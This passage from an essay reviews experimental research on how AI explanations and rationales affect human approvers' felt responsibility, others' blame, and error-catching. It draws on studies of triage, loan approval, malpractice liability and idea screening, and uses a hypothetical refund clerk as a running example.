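*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of pandemic triage with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. They sent patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional worked alone first and then with three AI agents in turn. An advising agent left every decision to the person. A task-sharing agent divided the patients between itself and the person, who could change the division. An autonomous agent made every decision, following priorities the person had set in a questionnaire beforehand, and the person could only watch.

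This qualitative study relied on interviews and on what participants said while working, and used ratings mainly to prompt further questions. Average agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" was 4.58 out of 5 with the advising agent and 4.16 with the task-sharing one. One person missed the task-sharing round because of a technical fault. Among the other six, the drop is equivalent to two or three people each choosing the next answer down. Participants felt least responsible with the autonomous agent.

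Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their choices emerge late, as they did with the questionnaire. But participants also couldn't overrule the autonomous agent, which was what made them uncomfortable, and everyone met the agents in the same order. The study therefore can't show that the delay itself made a difference.

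All three agents offered explanations, but the professionals mostly didn't read them. One said that reading an explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, the professionals still called the explanations useful. They felt most responsible with the advising agent, which is the closest of the three to an approval screen. The content of explanations they hadn't read can't have caused this.

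The researchers built the advising agent's advice from the choices of ten non-experts. Many participants thought it represented what doctors generally do, so they changed their decision when the advice differed from their own choice. One participant ignored the explanations for the same reason.

### People look longer when the AI disagrees

People skim explanations even without the time pressure of clinical work. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (in most groups with an explanation) and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

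Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the answer that contradicted the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. The researchers concede that they designed the test badly by putting it in the easiest task, where every participant had already picked the right answer and the AI agreed.

Quick decisions weren't careless, either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over twenty seconds, presumably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

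When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants spent only about half as long (54%) on their final one. The triage professionals also asked for explanations most often when the agent's choice differed from their own. Saving attention for disagreements is sensible, but it may work poorly for approvers. The refund clerk has no first choice for the agent to contradict unless the shop asks for one. A clerk who expects to approve 40 ordinary-looking refunds has little reason to study the rationale, even for the eleven fraudulent ones, because they look ordinary too.

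A brief look may still be enough to persuade people. Among participants with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none. That estimate is very rough (95% interval 2 to 22), and the people who saw texts took part in a later round with a different AI model, so the texts may not explain the whole difference.

Skimming also makes the experiments on written rationales harder to interpret. Nobody knows how much of the long rationales Margondai's students read, so the small average drop in their sense of ownership could come from merely seeing a long rationale, or from a larger drop among the few who read it.

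### Reading the reasons instead of checking the schedule

People who do read the reasons may look less at what they are approving. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person did this once with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six changes either way, and were about equally confident.

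Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking. The shares of viewing time alone can't show this, because reading any added text lowers the schedule's share. Based on the average viewing times, about two thirds of the fall in that share would have happened even if staff had looked at the schedule for as long as before. The rest comes from a drop in average time on the schedule from 124 to 104 seconds, which was not statistically reliable.

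The researchers' interpretation still has some support. Total viewing time was almost identical with and without reasons (162 and 163 seconds), as you would expect if people gave the task a fixed amount of time and spent some of it on the reasons instead of the schedule. Three participants never noticed the explanations, so any effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

If the same thing happens on approval screens, a clerk could read the rationale, look at fewer orders and feel more diligent. That is a guess, since Rollwagen and colleagues asked about confidence and trust but not responsibility.

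### Choosing not to know

An approver can also leave an explanation unopened on purpose. Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for cases where people use ignorance to excuse a self-serving choice. In the standard experiment, by Dana and colleagues (2007), one person chooses between a larger and a smaller payment for themselves. The choice also determines what a stranger gets, but the stranger's payments stay hidden unless the person clicks to see them, which is free. Some people don't click and take the larger payment. People who see the stranger's payments from the start choose the fair option more often, so at least some of those who don't click seem to be avoiding a reason to be fair. Hüholt summarises this research as showing that ignorance lets people act selfishly while protecting their self-image.

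As with John's unread booklet, ignorance of this kind is a poor excuse, but people may *feel* excused by it. A clerk who doesn't open a "show reasons" link might then feel no more responsible than one who never had the link.

Hüholt ran two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, to test whether people avoid explanations of an AI's moral decisions. Everyone read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. The accident would hurt people in the moral version and only damage property in the neutral version. Participants said what they would do, saw what the AI decided, and then chose whether to open an explanation.

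Most participants opened the explanation. In the first experiment, 88% opened it in the neutral version and 85% in the moral one. In the second, the figures were 85% and 86%. Participants expected to feel worse when reading about the moral cases, but overall this didn't make them less likely to open the explanation. The table splits these results by whether the AI had made the same choice as the participant.

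| Version | Opened it when the AI agreed | Opened it when the AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, neutral | 84% | 91% |
| Experiment 1, moral | 88% | 77% |
| Experiment 2, neutral | 79% | 91% |
| Experiment 2, moral | 85% | 87% |

The 77% makes it look as though people avoided hearing why they might be wrong about a matter of life and death, but only 50 participants were in that position. The pattern did not recur in the second experiment, where Hüholt made sure that people disagreed with the AI about equally often in both versions.

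Participants in the second experiment who reported a stronger wish to defend their original judgement were less likely to open the explanation. When the AI had disagreed with them, each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 55% lower odds of opening it. Hüholt measured this wish but did not vary it, so it may not have caused the avoidance. One of the items asked how much participants had thought about their own decision when evaluating the AI's, which an open-minded person might also do.

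The 85% figure from these experiments is a poor guide to how many clerks would open a rationale. Participants had to wait 90 seconds whether or not they opened the explanation, so declining it saved no time and left them with nothing to read. They saw one unfamiliar case and had no stake in it. For a clerk, reading a rationale takes extra time, and the clerk may have seen hundreds of similar ones before.

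### When an explanation could cost the reader money

The main experiment in Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, gave people a financial reason to avoid explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

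For some participants, the explanation showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were non-White or female. This made them more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment therefore had a reason not to find out about the penalty, since they would then have to choose between their bonus and treating borrowers fairly.

These participants were more eager than the others to see the AI's prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to decline the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports a gap of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to possible unfairness. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. Chan's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes this detail as whether the borrower's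 phone number was odd or even.

This is good evidence that some people deliberately avoid explanations. If participants had just wanted to finish quickly, they would have skipped the predictions too. The larger bonus can't easily explain the gap either, because the same gap should then have appeared with the phone numbers.

Still, most of the people who declined the explanation would probably have done so without the incentive. Altiorem describes the 8.8-point rise as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% of the people with a fixed bonus also declined, even though they had no money at stake. Some may have wanted to avoid unpleasant news about discrimination, but others may just have seen no use for the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that only about 45% of participants chose to see explanations. This roughly fits Altiorem's figures if it refers to the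 people whose bonus depended on repayment.

Chan's comparisons support the view that people avoid an explanation more when it could reveal unfairness *and* acting on it could cost them money. Hüholt's results suggest that discomfort alone has little effect, at least in imaginary cases. The risk of losing money or self-respect can't account for the whole difference between 85% uptake in Hüholt's experiments and roughly half in Chan's. Hüholt's participants had nothing better to do while they waited, and many of Chan's declined explanations even though their pay didn't depend on the answer.

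Bonuses can also encourage scrutiny. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help, and they followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. That bonus rewarded correct answers, whereas Chan's rewarded repayment, even if the AI had picked the borrower unfairly. Similarly, the shop's clerks have good reason to look for a line about a shared bank account if they are paid for catching fraud, but if they are paid per batch approved, finding that line could mean an hour of unpaid checking.

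Chan's registered outcomes don't include felt responsibility, so it's unclear whether people who declined the explanation felt less responsible for the loans. They might have felt innocent, or guilty about not looking. Approvers could also use ignorance to feel less responsible while still making the decision themselves, unlike Hüholt's donors, who shed some responsibility by delegating.

People may also decline explanations because they misjudge how useful the explanations are. In a second experiment, which involved no conflict over fairness, Chan's participants considered a loan that an AI had marked as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable,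 because if the gap was behind the rating, they now knew not to trust the rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the instructions took participants through this reasoning, in which case it rose by 23.7%.

The clerk could easily make the same mistake. If the agent recommends refusing a refund and the clerk knows that the customer's address is a student residence with 200 tenants, the clerk should be more curious about the agent's reasons, because many claims from that address would be a poor reason to refuse. But knowing about the residence may make the clerk feel well enough informed to leave the rationale unopened.

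## Do explanations change whom others blame?

A clerk who doesn't open the AI's rationale may feel innocent of the eleven fraudulent refunds, but managers and customers will judge that for themselves. In the most direct test so far, an ordinary explanation did not measurably change whom people blamed. Observers have cared much more about what the AI advised and whether the person followed it.

### Blaming a system that explains itself

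In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, a technology firm's AI rejected Taylor's application for a software developer job. One group read no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI classed Taylor as non-critical despite worrying symptoms. The ordinary explanation was that Taylor had no pre-existing conditions, and the discriminatory one was Taylor's gender or race. Taylor then either received medication or died.

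Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved. Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not significantly change the blame for any of them. Roughly 770 people read either an ordinary explanation or none, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

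Discriminatory explanations raised blame only for the humans. The type of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer in the hiring experiment and 6% to 7% in the hospital experiments. For the user, it accounted for 8% in the hiring experiment and 2% and 1% in the hospital experiments. Whether the patient died had a larger effect on blame for the user than the type of explanation did, accounting for 7% to 8% of the variation.

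The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its presence. But participants who read no explanation had no particular reason to suspect discrimination, so the experiments compared an AI that openly discriminated with one that, as far as participants knew, didn't. The experiments therefore can't show whether people blame a company more when it reveals a fault than when it hides one that they later discover.

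The results are also hard to apply to the refund clerk, because the "user" was the firm or the hospital. No employee approved the AI's decision, so nobody could have read the explanation and stopped the harm. When Lima and colleagues asked participants to justify their ratings of the AI, 194 people mentioned its users, for example by writing that humans should still review such decisions. These participants blamed the user about 0.45 points more than others did. A named clerk who had reviewed the decision and clicked "approve" might well be blamed in the same way.

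An older experiment did find that explanations affect blame. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they didn't blame the robot less. The effect was stronger with the more autonomous robot.

Kim and Hinds drew on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, recount that when such a robot behaved inexplicably, nurses accused their co-workers of disturbing it. An explanation could clear a colleague by giving people a better account of what went wrong. The stories about Taylor included no colleague to suspect, which may be why explanations had no such effect. If the shop's managers suspect the clerk of altering the batch, a note that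 the agent relied on a faulty courier file would help the clerk. It wouldn't help much if they already know that the agent made the mistake and the clerk approved it.

### When a doctor disagrees with the AI

Medical malpractice experiments resemble approval more closely because a person has the final say. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

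In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas US courts use lay juries. In the table, a higher score means people found the doctor's decision more reasonable.

| Study and sample | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice |
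| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobia and colleagues, US adults | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Same, German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Same, German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | ≈ 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the figure marked ≈, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. In the 2021 study, the benefit of following the AI was 1.22 points with either dose. In the newer US sample, it was 0.42 points with either dose, about a third as much. Among German adults, it was 0.30 points with the standard dose and almost nothing with the other. The benefit seems real but varies considerably between samples, and it isn't clear why it shrank in the US.

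People might judge an error more harshly when someone, or something, else at the scene got the answer right, so participants may not have objected to disobeying the AI as such. As Tobia and colleagues point out, when the patient came to harm, the AI had been wrong if the doctor accepted its advice and right if the doctor rejected it.

A radiology experiment found the same asymmetry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when they were told nothing about an AI, compared with half when they were told that an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when they were told that the AI had found it.

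The six-point benefit of making the same mistake as the AI could easily be due to chance, since each condition had at most about 270 people. The penalty for missing something the AI had found is about three times as large and much harder to attribute to chance.

Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that actually contain an abnormality. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information lowered the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. The researchers add that people who know an AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

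A confidence score might not protect the clerk. An error rate describes the system in general and can make a particular mistake look ordinary. A score of 61% on the fraudulent batch would be a warning about that batch, and observers might blame the clerk for ignoring it. The jurors also received the error rates after the event, while a score on the approval screen would have been available when the clerk decided.

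None of these medical experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team's follow-up with 282 participants, suggests that radiologists' working methods affect how much others blame them. A clerk may also be able to reduce blame by working differently, whatever the agent displays.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra found in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) that advice also affects how people punish real behaviour. Observers could punish people who had behaved selfishly, but unlike the medical ratings, this cost them some of their own money. Compared with when no advice was given, they punished selfish people more if those people had ignored advice to be generous, and less if they had followed advice to be selfish. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made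 no difference to the punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the moral and legal impact of an accident, protecting the system and the people who designed and run it.

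One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Their actions made the accident much worse, but they had acted on bad information from a control room that others had designed. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

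Case studies like this show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Experiments have had mixed results. The lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues support Elish, since observers held a human more responsible when the partner was an AI. In a small experiment by Carro and Lagnado, however, people judged an AI more severely than its user on causality, blame and foreseeability. On average, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38. North Carolina State University describes an experiment in which people usually blamed a robot if they thought it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it.

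These results may depend on what the human did. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the user's contribution in their story was innocuous, while the AI's broke a moral norm. An approver does more than the monitor in the robot experiment, so people are probably more likely to blame the clerk, even if approving a batch takes two seconds and the shop expects hundreds a day.

A displayed rationale could make the clerk's position worse by creating a record that the clerk "was told". The operators at Three Mile Island could at least point to the missing indicator. If the clerk's screen included the line "eleven of these orders share a bank account", a manager could retrieve it months later and ask why the clerk had paid. The record would show that the line was on the screen, but not that the clerk had time to read it. Permanent records of this kind already exist in medicine, where some institutions store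 an AI's findings alongside the images the radiologist reads, as *Radiologist burnout* notes.

The medical experiments suggest that the effect of such a record depends on its contents. If it shows a warning, the clerk resembles the radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. If it contains only a convincing case for paying, the clerk resembles the doctor who followed bad advice, and observers may be more lenient. A long rationale that argues for payment but mentions the shared account in the fourteenth line would be especially bad for the clerk, because it would encourage approval and still count as a warning afterwards.

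This is an inference from related evidence. To test it, researchers would have to describe the same approved mistake to different observers and vary only the rationale on the approver's screen. None of the studies above did this.

### Does an approver need reasons to deserve blame?

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether explanations make blame fairer. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who decides with an AI's help can't be responsible without access to an explanation.

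1. When a decision made with an AI wrongs someone, it is important that some person can fairly answer for it.
2. Developers and owners may have been unable to foresee the wrong, so this often has to be the person who makes the particular decision.
3. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing.
4. Someone who relies on an opaque system doesn't know enough unless an explanation of its recommendation is available.
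5. The person therefore needs an explanation, and the most suitable kind gives reasons for the recommendation.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a hiring manager whose AI system ranks April, a Black woman, last. Suppose April's race or gender influenced the ranking and Herbert has no way of finding out. If he rejects her, he may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. April might then have nobody to hold responsible for the discrimination.

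The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because people can know enough about a decision without knowing the AI's reasons. The clerk could look up the bank accounts, or phone the courier, and learn everything that matters about a refund. Approving a payment without knowing whether it is justified may also be blameworthy in itself. A clerk who is aware of not knowing this is in a different position from John, who thought his switch was for a light.

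Baum and colleagues' best reply is about cases where the person and the AI disagree. Each may have information that the other lacks, and the person can't combine it without seeing what the AI relied on. If the clerk finds an order suspicious and the agent recommends paying, the clerk can't tell without reasons whether the agent saw a confirmation from the courier or missed what worried the clerk. This is a good argument for giving reasons when people disagree with an AI, but it is weaker for the 40 ordinary-looking refunds, where the clerk has no view of their own and would learn more from checking the orders.

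Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). They discuss post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after reaching a decision.

1. A post-hoc explanation makes an AI look as though it acts for reasons, and makes the people who receive the explanation look as though they understand and control the decision.
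2. Observers tend to blame whoever seems to act for reasons or to be in control.
3. Many post-hoc explanations don't describe how the system works, or give people nothing they can act on, so the understanding and control are false.
4. Explanations can therefore shift blame unfairly from developers to the AI and to people with no real power over it.

Developers can make this worse, because they choose what the explanations contain. Lima and colleagues focus on the people the AI decides about, such as a loan applicant who learns that they have too little collateral. They leave users to future research, but note that users may absorb blame from developers because users are closer to the harm. The argument seems to extend naturally to approvers, who look even more in control because they have a button to press.

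The 2022 argument is weakest in its factual prediction that explanations shift blame. Three of the four authors tested part of this prediction in the 2023 experiments and found that an ordinary explanation didn't raise blame for the AI or lower it for the developer. In defence of the argument, those explanations were a sentence long and didn't suggest that anyone could have changed the decision. Participants also never rated how much Taylor was to blame, so the prediction about people with false control remains untested. If a company used a misleading rationale to blame a clerk, that would be unfair to the clerk even if most observers weren't misled.

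The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Baum and colleagues ask when a person is responsible, while Lima and colleagues mostly ask whom people hold responsible. An explanation can make a clerk look responsible without giving them the knowledge that would make them responsible.

For approvers, it matters a lot whether they can check a reason and act on it. A clerk who is told "Eleven orders share a bank account" can verify the claim and hold back those orders, even if the agent's recommendation really came from something else. "These refunds are consistent with company policy" gives the clerk almost nothing to check, but it would still appear in the record. Baum and colleagues' argument supports showing the first kind of reason, and Lima and colleagues' objection applies mainly to the second.

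### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

Approvers and observers judge the same decision from different evidence. The clerk knows how long they looked at the screen, what they noticed and how many other batches were waiting. A manager sees the log and already knows about the fraud. A warning that the clerk overlooked can't make them feel more responsible when they approve the batch, but it can greatly increase how much the manager blames them later. Once the clerk learns of the warning, how responsible they feel and how much the manager blames them may become more similar.

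Nyilasy's participants also held others more responsible than themselves for the same kind of mistake. Other findings suggest that how responsible people feel and how much they blame others don't always change together. Leib and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people felt the same shared responsibility whether their advice came from an AI or a human. In the 2025 experiment, however, observers held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. These were separate studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would fit the idea that observers see a human adviser as sharing the guilt in a way that an AI can't.

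An observer's judgment of responsibility may not match the punishment they choose. The observers who saw AI-advised people as more responsible didn't punish them more. A manager could think the clerk highly responsible for the lost €880 and still give only a mild warning, or think the agent mostly at fault but dismiss the clerk because the agent can't be dismissed. If the shop told the manager how often the agent misses fraud, the manager might forgive the clerk, but the clerk might still feel just as bad about not noticing the bank account.

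## Does feeling responsible make approvers catch more errors?

Felt responsibility is useful to the shop mainly if it makes the clerk check the batch more carefully before approving it on Monday. Feeling bad on Thursday about missing the shared bank account won't get the €880 back. The evidence that feeling responsible makes people check more carefully is thinner than most might expect, because most of the relevant experiments changed whether people had to justify their decisions, or what an AI showed them, without measuring how responsible they felt.

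The assumption depends on a trade-off between effort and risk. In simplified form, a check that takes effort c is worth making if

q × d × r > c

Here q is the chance that the batch contains an error, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, and r is how much the clerk would mind having let it through. Feeling responsible raises r. A clerk who thinks that the agent or its developer will answer for mistakes has a low r and skips the check. But if the fraud leaves no trace on the clerk's screen, d is zero and the check is pointless however much the clerk cares.

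Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which examining the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which people routinely hand their thinking over to a chatbot. Overreliance fell when Vasconcelos offered larger bonuses, which made mistakes more costly. Matschak and colleagues found that people who assigned the AI more responsibility followed more of its wrong advice, although those people may just have been describing what they had done.

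### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists have studied a related idea, "accountability", which is the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under rather specific conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a decision than how it turned out. It should also be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

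These conditions rule out easier ways of coping. If the clerk knows that the manager hates complaints about late refunds, the simplest defence is to approve everything. If the clerk hears about an audit only after approving a batch, the clerk puts effort into defending the approval. If the shop judges the clerk only on whether fraud got through, the clerk can reject anything unusual without looking into it.

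In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduced errors among students using a fallible computer aid in a simulated flight task. The students made errors of commission when they followed a wrong instruction despite contrary readings on other instruments, and errors of omission when they missed a problem because the aid hadn't announced it. Students who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit, so holding a clerk accountable for batches per hour probably won't improve checking.

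The same group had already presented accountability as a remedy for this bias in Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In an unplanned analysis, however, pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

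The pilot study is unusual in linking something close to felt responsibility with catching errors, but it shows only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both check their instruments and describe themselves as accountable, in which case making another pilot feel accountable might not change anything. The failed intervention suggests that the feeling is hard to induce, at least in people whose training has presumably already instilled it.

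This research also may not fully apply to AI agents. Wilkins, whose thesis reviews it for work with automation, notes that most of it concerns people dealing with other people and that it's unclear how far it carries over. Language models also give reasons for their instructions, which the aids in these cockpit studies didn't do, and the clerk can repeat those reasons as a justification. A clerk who expects questions from the manager could look for evidence about the orders, but remembering the agent's claim that the courier lost the parcels is much less work and might satisfy the manager.

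### Screening ideas with and without a rationale

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a rationale like this keeps people from correcting an AI. The researchers ran the experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 228 evaluators included 72 experts, such as MIT Solve staff and judges, and most of the others were students. They made about 3,000 decisions on which of 48 real early-stage innovations submitted to a health equity competition should advance to the next round.

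Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendations, GPT-4's recommendations alone to pass or fail each submission, and the same recommendations with a written rationale. The researchers call the rationales "narratives" because, as a co-author says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, "it's not really AI explaining itself".

GPT-4 applied five criteria. Three were fairly objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two were subjective, such as whether the submission was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. The table gives the percentage of submissions that evaluators passed, calculated from the paper's regressions.

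| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with narrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. Evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time when they worked without it, 73% when they saw only its recommendations and 75% when they also saw its narratives. The narratives made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, where they led evaluators to reject another 11.5% of the submissions (p = .006). Based on the averages in the paper, GPT-4 recommended rejecting about 17 of the 48 submissions on these grounds. Experts and students responded similarly.

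More agreement with GPT-4 could be an improvement if GPT-4 was right, so the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. According to the abstract of a later version, published by the research network TECHNIS for a November 2026 seminar, recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding narratives did not. Evaluators who saw narratives followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject too readily and turned away many more submissions that the experts would have kept. The narratives also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, which iStart describes as cases where someone correctly spots a flawed recommendation and doesn't follow it.

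Lane and colleagues think that evaluators relied on persuasive text instead of checking the submission themselves. In the 2025 version, their evidence comes from mouse clicks. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective grounds without giving reasons, evaluators who clicked around more became more inclined to reject it, relative to people working without AI. The researchers found no such pattern when GPT-4 gave a narrative explaining its decision. They suggest that evaluators who were given no reasons had to work out for themselves what was wrong, and that a narrative let them skip this step.

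This is plausible, but clicks are a crude measure of checking, and the researchers did not randomly assign them. For rejections on objective grounds, more clicking went with *more* overriding in the narrative condition. Time pressure could also explain much of the result. Evaluators had two and a half minutes for each submission, and the rationales ran to around 200 words for each of the five criteria. Reading them all would have required about 400 words a minute, with no time left for the submission. The ward managers studied by Rollwagen and colleagues seemed to face similar time pressure. Narratives might do less harm to clerks who have plenty of time, but few do.

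GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would probably give better recommendations, leaving evaluators fewer errors to correct, but it might also write more convincing narratives for the errors that remained. The result is not unique to start-ups. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when family doctors and laypeople judged medical images.

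Lane and colleagues recorded evaluators' confidence after each decision, but the paper doesn't report how responsible the evaluators felt. Those who saw narratives may have cared less because GPT-4 seemed to have done the thinking, or they may have cared just as much and believed that reading the reasons fulfilled their duty. Reminding people of their responsibility could help in the first case, but in the second it might only make them read the narrative more carefully.

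A manager who reads only approvers' written reasons may have trouble telling who made the better decisions. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, participants had to justify their reports of illegal posts in writing. The group that saw arguments for and against resisted some of the AI's mistakes better than the group that saw a single suggestion. But independent coders rated the two groups' justifications about equally on how deeply they reasoned and how many relevant points they covered.

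### Deciding before the AI does

In interviews, some of the MIT Solve evaluators suggested a different remedy, which was to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people stop and think instead of accepting an answer out of habit. A screen might ask for the person's decision before showing the recommendation, make them wait briefly, or hide the explanation until they ask for it.

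The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think*, by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), which compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations in a task about replacing ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

Later results are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, cite their own experiment in which people could request different kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect overreliance.

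Recording a judgment first could plausibly increase felt responsibility as well as accuracy. If the clerk writes "hold these eleven" and then approves them after seeing the agent's recommendation, the change of mind is on record and hard to blame on the agent. But it could also lower felt responsibility, because a clerk who writes "pay" and then sees the agent agree feels backed by a second opinion.

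No study seems to have compared cognitive forcing with an ordinary screen and measured both felt responsibility and accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues asked about things like trust and mental effort, but not about felt responsibility. All participants in the experiments by Matschak and colleagues and by Spillner and colleagues gave their own answer first, so those experiments can't show what difference doing so made. We therefore don't know whether cognitive forcing works partly by making people feel that a decision is theirs, or only by giving them something to compare with the AI's answer.

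The technique also works only if the person can form a useful judgment. If the shop asked the clerk to decide on 40 ordinary-looking refunds, the clerk would write "pay" 40 times and the agent would agree each time. This would slow the clerk down without catching any of the fraud.

### Rejecting more without catching more

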